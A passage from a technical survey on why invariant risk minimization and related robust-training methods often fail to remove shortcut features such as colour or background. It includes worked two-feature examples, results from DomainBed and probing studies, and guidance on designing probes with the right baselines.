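Other results from the study suggest that IRM still used the identity to some extent. A fully invariant model could reach an estimated 80% on the reversed data, but IRM reached about 57–63%, although weak text features could explain part of this shortfall. Among comments with the same toxicity label, IRM's error rates also differed by about 30 points between comments about Black people and other comments, compared with about 50 points for ERM.

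The overall rate of toxic predictions would have hidden most of this, because under IRM it differed by only 2.4 points between the two sets of comments. In the reversed data, comments about the identity are mostly non-toxic, so the real evidence lowers their rate of toxic predictions while the learned shortcut raises it. The two effects can nearly cancel, so the comparison should be made among comments with the same label.

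The researchers also investigated what IRM relied on instead. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be longer for longer comments. IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed data with sums. With averages, it fell to 50% on both the training distribution and the reversed data, so it had apparently found nothing stable to use. With sums, it was probably using comment length, which had a stable link to toxicity across these environments. The researchers expect length to be less useful on a platform such as Twitter, which limits it. A test for reliance on identity would not detect this reliance on length.

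They also chose settings with the help of the test environment, so the accuracies are probably higher than someone without such data could expect.

### A zero penalty with colour still in use

The failures so far could come from imperfect training or limited data, but Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can select a predictor that uses the shortcut even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

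Return to the two-feature model of shape and colour, but let shape agree with the label 90% of the time, so that E[*gy*] = 0.8. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, so E[*cy*] is 0.6 and 0.5. Since shape and colour are independent given the label, E[*gc*] = 0.8·E[*cy*]. For an output *v*₁*g* + *v*₂*c*, the condition for zero penalty is then

*v*₁² + *v*₂² + 1.6·E[*cy*]·*v*₁*v*₂ = 0.8*v*₁ + E[*cy*]·*v*₂.

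Moving everything to one side and collecting the terms that contain E[*cy*] gives

E[*cy*]·*v*₂(1.6*v*₁ − 1) + (*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 0.8*v*₁) = 0.

This can hold for two different values of E[*cy*] only if both parts are zero. The first part requires *v*₂ = 0 or *v*₁ = 1/1.6 = 0.625. If *v*₂ = 0, the second part allows the zero output and 0.8*g*, which is the best rule based on shape alone. If *v*₁ = 0.625, the second part gives *v*₂² = 0.5 − 0.390625 = 0.109375, so *v*₂ = ±0.331.

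The outputs 0.625*g* ± 0.331*c* therefore have zero penalty however strongly colour correlates with the label, so adding environments cannot rule them out. With the positive sign, the four possible scores are ±0.956 and ±0.294, which match the values in the paper.

With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 selects the zero-penalty output with the lowest training loss. When the penalty is zero, the loss equals (1 − E[*oy*])/2, where *o* is the output. The loss is 0.18 in both environments for 0.8*g*, but 0.15 and 0.17 for the output that uses colour, so IRMv1 selects the output that uses colour.

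| | ERM | Shape only | IRMv1, very large penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.69*g* + 0.25*c* | 0.8*g* | 0.625*g* + 0.33*c* |
| Loss, colour agrees 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, colour agrees 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss, colour agrees 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Change in score after repainting | 0.49 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy in all three | 90% | 90% | 90% |

IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does, and its loss is higher when the colours are reversed. Raising the penalty weight increases both, because it moves the solution steadily from ERM's towards the one in the last column. More training environments would help only if they lowered the average agreement between colour and label to about 71% or less.

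All three predictors make the same class decisions because the weight on shape is always larger than the weight on colour. This limits the practical harm in the example, but it also means that the usual test, accuracy on reversed data, would not detect any use of colour.

Real networks showed a milder version of the problem. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST images 100 times with random settings. On the original benchmark, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the new correlations, their losses were about equal, whereas the theory predicts a higher loss for IRMv1. The failure became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, as in the two-feature model.

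Strict IRM would reject the predictor that uses colour, because it requires images with the same score to have the same average label in every training environment. Images that score 0.294 have an average label of 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a solution to the strict problem minimises the worst loss across all environments, including unseen ones.

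Those conditions matter because Kamath and colleagues also construct a case where strict IRM chooses poorly. Two features each have a stable link to the label, but the loss from using the second varies between environments. If that loss is lower in the training environments, strict IRM selects the second feature, even though the first has a lower worst-case loss.

### Too few environments for the number of shortcuts

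Colored MNIST has two training environments and one shortcut. Real images may contain many shortcuts, and combinations of them can look stable across environments even when each one varies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments are needed to prevent this.

In this model, the label determines the average values of the core features and the shortcut features, with random Gaussian variation around them. The core averages are the same in every environment, while the shortcut averages vary between environments. The image is a function of all these features.

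If that function is linear, the number of environments has to exceed the number of shortcut dimensions. Then, under mild conditions, any linear representation that satisfies strict IRM with a non-zero head contains no shortcut features. With fewer environments, and linearly independent shortcut averages, some representation satisfies strict IRM, includes shortcut information and has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only core features.

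For example, suppose there are two shortcuts, pasture and fences, each with variance 1. For cows, pasture averages 2 in the first country and 1 in the second, while fences average 1 in the first and 2 in the second. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign. Each shortcut is more informative in one country than in the other, but their sum is equally informative in both, averaging 3 for cows and −3 for camels. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both countries, so the sum satisfies strict IRM's constraint. A third country where both shortcuts average 2 for cows would reveal the problem, because the sum would average 4 there.

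The accepted predictor might not use the core features at all. In the example, the sum alone classifies about 98% of images correctly. If the core features gave only 84% accuracy, a predictor based entirely on pasture and fences would satisfy the constraint and be more accurate in both training countries than one based on the core features. In a country where the correlations were reversed, the same predictor would be right about 2% of the time.

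For nonlinear networks, even this many environments does not prevent a classifier from using the shortcut. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that outputs only the core features when the shortcut values are close to those seen in training. Otherwise, it also outputs the shortcut features, and the head uses both as ERM would.

Almost all training inputs fall in the first region, so the IRM penalty is tiny. The fraction outside it shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut dimensions grows. With 100 dimensions and one reasonable choice of region, the bound on this fraction is about four in a million. But in an environment whose shortcut averages are far enough from those in training, nearly all inputs fall in the second region. The network then behaves like one trained with ERM, and if the correlations are also reversed strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

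The tests described above would miss the network's use of the shortcut in this construction. Changing the shortcut in a training image to another value within the training range would leave the prediction unchanged. Reversing the correlation at the strength seen in training would not reveal the problem either, because cows and camels would only swap shortcut values within that range. A thorough test must also use shortcut values outside the training range.

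The theorem proves that such a network exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply, in effect, that such a network will often score better on the objective than the invariant predictor, because it has a lower loss on the few inputs outside the familiar region.

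### Features that identify the environment

Experiments in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrate a failure in which overlap between environments is also central. Strict IRM constrains only feature values that occur in more than one environment, so it has no effect if each value occurs in only one.

A network can achieve this by encoding which environment an image came from. In Guo and colleagues' variant of Colored MNIST, 90% of the labels are positive in one training environment and 10% in the other. Three colours carry information about both the environment and the label.

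Suppose the network could identify the environment perfectly. With labels of ±1, it could output 0.8 for every image in the first environment and −0.8 for every image in the second. In each environment, E[*o*²] and E[*oy*] both equal 0.64, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The loss is 0.18, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor based on shape if shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, as in the original benchmark. Minimising the IRMv1 objective would therefore favour predicting from the environment over predicting from shape.

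IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the parameter controlling the strength of the colour correlation exceeded 0.75. Balancing the two classes within each environment did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues got much better results by adding a term that acts on the representation itself, making the features of each class overlap across environments. In the original Colored MNIST, the two training environments are so similar that telling them apart is of little use to a network, which helps explain why IRM worked there.

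### Large networks and similar environments

A network that fits its training data perfectly can satisfy IRM while using a shortcut. Lin and colleagues prove that any model with zero training loss solves both strict IRM and IRMv1. The loss cannot be negative, so a head with zero loss is the best one in every environment. The gradient is zero at that minimum, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero too. This holds whether the network classifies by shape, by colour or by memorising each image.

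They trained a three-layer network on Colored MNIST with ERM and measured the IRM penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the network learned colour, then fell to almost zero as it memorised the data. At that point, 60–70% of test predictions were still vulnerable to a change in colour. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

A low penalty on training data is not evidence that a large network ignores a shortcut. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) explain that large networks are easier to train, but their capacity to overfit undermines IRM much more than ERM. They respond by making the network sparse. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that fitting the training data perfectly can rule out invariance.

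Lin and colleagues instead replace the single head with a probability distribution over heads. They estimate one distribution from each environment's features and another from the pooled features, then penalise the difference in how well these explain the data. If the features contain a shortcut whose strength varies between environments, the distributions should differ. This brings the constraint closer to strict IRM, because it depends on how other heads could use the features as well as how the current head uses them.

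The penalty can become uninformative even without a perfect fit. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that a low training loss is enough to keep it small. If the losses across environments add up to at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2*L*δ, where *L* measures how quickly the gradient can change as the output is rescaled. A network can rely on a shortcut with almost no penalty when the environments are similar and the shortcut predicts the label well in all of them.

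In the two-feature model, the penalty weight above which IRMv1 favours shape rises sharply as colour agrees with the label more often. If shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, the shape-only output is 0.5*g*. If colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, the colour-only output 0.7*c* has a lower loss but a higher penalty, and the shape-only output has the lower IRMv1 objective once the penalty weight exceeds about 24. If colour agrees 98% and 99% of the time, the colour-only output is 0.97*c*, and the weight must exceed about 3,700.

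Yoshida and Slavakis try to simulate more diverse training environments. They first change the penalty so that it squares the gradient for each example before averaging. They then extrapolate beyond the observed environments by giving extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty, and can give the others negative weight. This outperformed earlier variants of IRM in their experiments on synthetic data and four image data sets.

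With noisy labels and squared loss, the new penalty is positive even for the ideal output 0.5*g*, because errors on individual examples no longer cancel in the average. A very large penalty weight would therefore push the output towards zero.

### What DomainBed established

The results of a large comparison published soon after IRM are consistent with these theoretical problems. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark suite and used 45,900 trained networks to compare nine methods on seven image data sets, under three ways of choosing settings. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%.

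The way of choosing settings made a large difference on Colored MNIST:

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM can find a predictor that relies much less on colour, but ordinary validation will not select it. Colour is the better cue in the original training environments, so choosing the most accurate model favours models that use it. Each figure in the table is also an average over every choice of test environment, so a moderate average can combine good results on environments that resemble the training data with near-total failure on the reversed one.

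DomainBed is six years old and its networks and methods are no longer current, but its conclusion about IRM has lasted better. Yoshida and Slavakis wrote in 2025 that IRM variants often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM, although they report that their own method does better than those variants.

These comparisons measure accuracy, which does not show whether a classifier ignores a shortcut. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that it was not known how invariant the features learned by these methods are. The study measured calibration instead, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is a useful addition to tests of whether a classifier uses a shortcut because, for squared loss, the strict IRM condition on the output amounts to perfect calibration in every environment.

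Checking calibration would reveal that the predictor from the Kamath example uses colour, even though its accuracy never changes. When the colours are reversed, it still gives a score of 0.96 to images whose shape and colour are both +1, although their labels are now evenly split between the two classes.

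## Reading the shortcut from the features

A probe can help show whether the encoder has removed a shortcut or the classifier head just doesn't use it, but what the probe's score shows depends heavily on the data and on the baseline we compare it with. If the shortcut is colour, for example, a badly designed probe can appear to detect colour in an encoder that represents only shape, or fail to detect colour that the encoder still represents.

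### How to run a probe

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the layer. To find out what a new head could use, take the last layer before the head.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that it cannot learn the shortcut while the probe trains.
3. Fit and score the probe on separate sets of held-out data, each with equal numbers of every combination of label and shortcut.
4. Run the same probe on an untrained encoder of the same design and on one trained with ERM.
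5. Try a linear probe and at least one nonlinear probe.
6. Repeat this for several training runs and report how much the scores vary.

Colored MNIST is easy to balance by recolouring the digits at random. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced set drawn from its training data would contain just 224 images. Held-out data with a more even mix of birds and backgrounds is more practical.

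The untrained encoder is a useful baseline because random weights still pass on much of the input. If a probe reads the shortcut equally well from the trained and untrained encoders, training has not made the shortcut easier to read. Comparing the probe's scores on ERM features and on invariantly trained features shows whether invariant training changed the features, unless both methods share a frozen encoder, as in the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues. In that case the two scores would be identical.

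Because the head is linear, a linear probe shows what a new head could read directly, but it cannot show that the shortcut is absent. Suppose shape *g* and colour *c* are each coded as +1 or −1, and an encoder outputs *g* and the product *gc*. Multiplying the two outputs gives *c*, so the encoder has kept the colour in full. But on balanced data, colour is uncorrelated with either output alone. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, would give both a weight of zero and do no better than guessing, while a small neural network could learn to multiply them. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, guarded against this by using five probes: a logistic regression, a gradient-boosted tree and three neural networks.

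With 1,000 balanced test images, chance can move a useless probe's accuracy about three percentage points either way. Differences between training runs can be much larger. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement*, probed for gender in models trained on data about 1,000 bank customers. For one method, the probe's accuracy averaged 51.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points. When single runs vary that much, an average close to 50% is weak evidence that the method removed the feature.

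### Why 50% is often the wrong baseline

About half the digits in Colored MNIST are red, but a probe for colour could score above 50% even if the encoder has removed colour. Shape and colour match in 65% of images in the first training environment and 70% in the second, so a probe could reach these scores on an encoder that outputs only shape.

If we fit the probe on the training data and score it on the reversed test set, the error is in the opposite direction. The probe has learned to rely on colour and shape matching, but in the test set both agree with the label, or both disagree with it, in only 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of images.

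| Encoder output | Fitted and scored on pooled training data | Fitted on training data, scored on reversed data | Fitted and scored on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 67.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Shape and colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 30% reflects only the reversed correlation, not unusually thorough removal. Scores between 30% and 100% on reversed data are hard to interpret. If the encoder passes on a faint trace of colour, the probe may combine it with shape, and the two effects could cancel out to give a score near 50%.

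Balanced data avoids this problem because shape and colour are related only through the label, so making colour independent of the label also makes it independent of shape.

Parikh and colleagues make the same argument about demographic groups. A representation may contain only features relevant to the task and still reveal a person's group, because those features correlate with group membership. A probe's accuracy in predicting the group therefore depends on the evaluation data as well as the model.

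Features can be independent of a person's group across the whole data set, or only among people with the same label. Independence within each label still holds when the label becomes more or less common in a group, while independence across the whole data set generally does not. In Colored MNIST, shape is independent of colour only among digits with the same label, and this is true in every environment.

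A probe's score over the whole data set can differ widely from its score within labels. On one tabular data set, Dutch, Parikh and colleagues trained an encoder to give its features the same distribution in both demographic groups. A probe for the group scored 0.52 over the whole data set, where 0.5 is about chance, but 0.79 within labels. For an encoder trained to match the distributions within each label, the probe scored 0.68 over the whole data set and 0.56 within labels. A probe run only on the whole data set would have ranked these encoders in the wrong order.

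Even balanced data does not guarantee a baseline of 50%. In another example from Parikh and colleagues, a disease is more severe in one group than in the other, so features that record severity would reveal the group even among patients with the same diagnosis. One way to estimate the right baseline is to probe an encoder trained on inputs without the shortcut, such as greyscale digits.

The baseline accuracy also rises when one value of the shortcut is more common. Oh and colleagues compare their gender probes on Adult, a set of census records, with a random-guess accuracy of 50%. The probes score between 66% and 69% for all eight methods compared, but about two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so a probe that always answered "man" would do about as well.

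### Measuring how easily a probe finds the shortcut

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two encoders even if it needs 20 examples to learn the shortcut from one and several hundred from the other. Description-length probing, proposed by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov in 2020, measures this difference. Mendelson and Belinkov used it to study shortcuts in language models in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021).

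Imagine a sender who knows the value of the shortcut for every example and a receiver who has only the feature vectors. The sender wants to transmit the values in as few bits as possible:

1. The sender transmits the first 2% of the values at one bit each, assuming that the shortcut has two values.
2. Sender and receiver each fit the same probe to the values transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. If the probe gave the true value a probability *p*, transmitting it costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is about 0.01 bits for *p* = 0.99, one bit for *p* = 0.5 and 6.6 bits for *p* = 0.01.
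4. They refit the probe on everything transmitted so far and continue with larger batches until the receiver has all the values.

Compression is the number of bits needed without the features divided by the number used with them. A value of 1 means the features did not help, and higher values mean the shortcut is easier to extract.

Without the features, encoding the true values for 1,000 examples takes 1,000 bits. If the first 20 examples take one bit each and the probe then gives every true value a probability of 0.99, the total is 20 + 980 × 0.0145 ≈ 34 bits, a compression of 29. With another encoder, the probe might give the true values a probability of only 0.6 for examples 21 to 310, and 0.99 after that. The total would then be about 244 bits, a compression of 4.1, although both probes end up equally accurate.

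Compression also depends on the number of examples and the sizes of the batches, so comparisons are meaningful only within the same probing set.

### What probes found in IRM and GroupDRO features

Oh and colleagues trained networks with ERM and IRM on Colored MNIST, and with ERM and GroupDRO on Waterbirds, then measured how accurately a probe classifier could predict the shortcut from the features. They also tested their own method, FarconVAE, which splits the fixed features from IRM or GroupDRO into one vector for the core information and one for the shortcut. FarconVAE's probe scores below are for the core vector. All figures are averages over five runs.

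| Data set and method | Label accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Shortcut read from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ERM | 16.91% | – | 97.65% |
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 66.27% | – | 100.00% |
| Colored MNIST, FarconVAE | 70.43% | – | 35.10% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 78.47% | 31.87% | 86.07% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.21% | 85.98% | 86.60% |
| Waterbirds, FarconVAE | 95.03% | 91.71% | 51.71% |

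IRM's label accuracy on the reversed colours was almost 50 points higher than ERM's, but its features still encoded the colour of every digit in all five runs. By the definitions used here, IRM trained the network to largely ignore colour but did not remove it from the features.

Oh and colleagues do not say, even in their appendix, which images they used to fit and score these probes. This hardly matters for IRM, because a score of 100% must come from colour itself. Shape alone predicts colour at most 70% of the time in any of the three environments, and even the true label would predict it only 90% of the time.

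The table does not include an untrained encoder for comparison. Colour is so easy to read from these images that an untrained network might also score close to 100%. The result therefore shows that IRM left colour in the features, but not that it made colour easier to read.

FarconVAE's 35.10% is harder to interpret. If the probe had been fitted and scored on data with the same correlations, it should have reached at least about 50% by always guessing one colour. A score this far below 50% suggests that the correlation reversed between fitting and scoring. In that case, the baseline for an encoder that outputs only shape is 30%. Alternatively, suppose that the features reveal only a prediction of the label that is right 70.43% of the time, whatever the colour. This prediction would match the colour in

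0.7043 × 0.1 + 0.2957 × 0.9 ≈ 34%

of test images. The reported score is well within one standard deviation of that, at 35.10% ± 3.35. FarconVAE may therefore have removed colour, and the score would be low only because the test reverses the correlation. But without the data split this remains a guess, and a probe on balanced data would be a much better test.

Oh and colleagues probably scored the Waterbirds probe on balanced data. In the training set, 95% of birds appear on the matching background, so features that predict the bird with 95% accuracy would also predict the background there with about 90% accuracy. FarconVAE's features allow 95% accuracy on the birds but only 51.71% on the background. If so, chance accuracy is 50%, and the two scores of about 86% show that both encoders retained a lot of information about the background.

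GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 54 points over ERM, but the probe's accuracy on the two models' features differed by only half a point, less than the variation between runs. This ERM model was unusually weak, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 60.0% with standard settings, but GroupDRO's features would still contain the background if its lead over ERM were smaller. Similarly, on CelebA, Deng and colleagues could read gender from GroupDRO's features with 92.5% accuracy.

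Training on the output can change the features too. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) examined Just Train Twice, which trains one model with ERM and then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. They estimated the mutual information between features and shortcut, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the shortcut. On a version of Colored MNIST with five colours and a strong correlation, the second model's features contained much information about the digit and little about its colour, unlike ERM's. On Waterbirds, however, its features still depended somewhat on the background, so the effect on the features has to be measured for each data set.

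Recent probes of features trained with IRMv1 are hard to find. The closest work is *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025), which trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, without labels. The autoencoder divides its features into an invariant part and a part specific to the environment. The environments differed in the position of a white square added to each digit in one data set, and in the digit's colour in the other.

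Linear probes identified the environment from the invariant part 55.6% of the time for squares and 58.3% for colours, compared with 100% from the other part. The right baseline is 50%, because the environment is unrelated to the digit. Norman and Meir describe the scores as near random. But the standard deviations over ten runs were 6.6 and 5.5 points, so each average is uncertain by only about two points, and a small trace of the environment probably remained. A nonlinear probe might have found more. The experiment is also weak evidence about IRMv1 because, unlike IRMv1, the tested method constrains the distribution of the features directly.

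### Debiased language models

Mendelson and Belinkov found that training a classifier to avoid a shortcut can make the shortcut easier to read from its features. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on two data sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They also used FEVER, a data set for checking claims against evidence.

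These data sets contain well-known shortcuts. Sentence pairs that share many words often have the label "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, while negative words such as "nobody" often appear in pairs labelled "contradiction". Models that rely on shared words fail when the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second.

The debiasing methods in the study use a weak model that captures the shortcut. One of them, debiased focal loss, trains the main model with the loss

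−(1 − *p*_b)^γ log *p*_m,

where *p*_b and *p*_m are the probabilities that the weak and the main model give to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one to which it gives a probability of 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. The main model thus learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails. Like the IRMv1 penalty, this loss depends only on outputs.

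Mendelson and Belinkov then probed each encoder for the shortcut, using equal numbers of examples with and without it. The table shows their results for shared words on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column is the accuracy on pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer.

| Encoder | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
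| Pre-trained, not fine-tuned | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model trained jointly | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the shortcut easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still, even as the classifier became much more robust. All eight debiased models in this test had higher compression than the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Raising γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, also raised compression.

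The effect seems fairly specific to the shortcuts, rather than a sign that debiasing makes all kinds of information easier to read. When Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine other linguistic properties, such as the tense of a sentence, they found that debiasing made little difference to how easily most of them could be read.

The probing sets were balanced for the shortcut but not for the combination of shortcut and label, so the probe might have picked up better information about the label instead of the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov report the same trends when they split the data by label, which makes this less likely.

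More robust models do not always encode the shortcut more clearly. On SNLI, two debiased models did better than the ordinary model where the shortcut misleads, even though their compression for shared words was lower (4.1 and 4.2, against 4.6). Across all the data sets and shortcuts, six of the seven correlations between robustness and compression were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, too few for any one to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. There is strong evidence that debiasing often leaves these shortcuts readable, but weaker evidence that more robust models generally encode them more clearly.

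### Does it matter if the classifier ignores it?

A common objection to probing is that the classifier may not use a shortcut that a probe can read from the features. Parikh and colleagues argue that being able to read group membership from features does not by itself explain unfair predictions. Deng and colleagues likewise say that their successful gender probe does not show that GroupDRO's original head relied on gender. An untrained encoder is the clearest example, because a probe may read a great deal from its features even though no one has trained a classifier to use them.

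The objection is correct about what a probe can prove, but whether the shortcut was removed or only ignored still matters if someone later changes the classifier head.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this by measuring the features and then replacing the head. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. In the training data, the proportion of women varies greatly between occupations, and only 15% of the software engineers are women. Three variants of the training data aimed to reduce the resulting bias:

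- Oversampling repeats biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men.
- Subsampling drops biographies to reach the same balance.
- Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband".

For each occupation, Orgad and colleagues compared the percentages of women and men whom the model classified correctly. The gap in the table is the sum of the absolute differences over all occupations. The researchers then froze each encoder, trained a new head on the original data and measured the gap again.

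| Training data | Gender compression | Gap, original head | Gap, fresh head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

With the original heads, the subsampled model had the smallest gap, although gender was much easier to read from its features than from those of the scrubbed model. The fresh head undid more than half of the subsampled model's improvement but hardly changed the scrubbed model's gap. It also raised the subsampled model's correlation between an occupation's gap and its proportion of women from 0.32 to 0.70, close to the 0.78 of the model trained on the original data.

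The gaps have the same order as the compression scores after retraining, but not before. Across individual models, compression explained about 5% of the variation in the gap with the original heads and 45% with the fresh ones. Readable gender information was therefore a poor guide to the current classifier's behaviour, but a better guide to a new head's. More than half of the variation remained unexplained even with fresh heads, so a compression score cannot predict a single model's gap with much confidence.

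In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues left the pre-trained encoder unchanged and trained only the head. Using subsampled data instead of the original data reduced the gap from 3.09 to 1.62. The encoder was the same in both cases, so a probe would have found the same amount of gender information in both.

Gender compression was 5.61 for the untrained encoder, 10.12 for the pre-trained encoder, and 4.12 after ordinary fine-tuning. Gender was therefore harder to read from the encoder fine-tuned on the original data than from one with random weights, even though the resulting classifier was biased. Without these comparisons, one might have taken 4.12 as a sign that training on the task had made the encoder represent gender.

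Debiasing can also change the features and the predictions together. Orgad and colleagues found this in a second task, where a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured how much better the model did on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Adding copies of the training examples with male terms replaced by female ones reduced this gap from 6.6 to 2.3 points and gender compression from 1.98 to 1.50. With a fresh head trained on the original data, the gap rose to 3.7 points, still well below the 6.1 points of a model without debiasing.

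## Why the shortcut survives training

Ordinary training builds both the core feature and the shortcut into the encoder. Robust training can then meet its objective largely by changing how much weight the head gives each. The evidence for this is strong for core features but more mixed for shortcuts.

### How both features get into the encoder

Gradient descent strengthens any feature that lowers the loss, and early in training both the core feature and the shortcut do. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ERM learns both in a small convolutional network. Each input has one patch that combines the two features and another that contains only noise.

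While the network's scores are close to zero, each feature grows in proportion to its average agreement with the label (E[*gy*] and E[*cy*]). With the correlations of Colored MNIST, these are 0.5 for the core feature and 0.7, on average, for the shortcut, so the shortcut starts out growing 1.4 times as fast. Chen and colleagues prove that the shortcut gains more than the core feature at every step, but the core feature keeps growing too. A network can therefore rely mainly on a shortcut while still learning the core feature.

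Pre-training is another source of both features. Most image classifiers in this literature start from an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they can represent birds and landscapes before any training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took such an encoder and, without training it on Waterbirds, fitted only a head on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they trained the encoder on Waterbirds first. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of how a training method affects features.

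### What a new head can recover

Kirichenko and colleagues developed last-layer retraining to find out whether ERM encoders contain the core feature:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the biased data.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Fit a new linear head on held-out data with equal numbers of every combination of label and shortcut. On Waterbirds, each fit uses 133 images per combination, or 532 in total.

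The new head raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs shortcut labels for the whole training set.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

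| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background did badly when the background was misleading. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on grey images.

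Since these networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, their ability to recognise birds could come from that pre-training. The Dominoes experiments avoid this problem. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and is a harder picture, showing either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

When the two halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new head could still recover the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles. When the halves matched 99% or 95% of the time, a new head was nearly as accurate on all three tasks as a network trained without the shortcut. ERM can therefore fail to learn a core feature, but in these experiments it did so only when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn than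 the shortcut.

The encoders must also have contained the shortcut, because the original heads relied on it. Last-layer retraining therefore shows that ERM encoders contain both features.

A new head cannot correct every bias. An ImageNet classifier followed an object's shape instead of its texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Fitting only a new head on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

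### What robust training adds to ERM features

If GroupDRO improved the encoder's core features, its advantage over ERM should remain after both get a new head fitted on balanced data. Izmailov and colleagues found that the advantage mostly disappears. The table shows worst-group accuracy, where the groups for the satellite images are regions of the world.

| Data set | ERM, original head | ERM, new head | GroupDRO, original head | GroupDRO, new head |
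|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Civil Comments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

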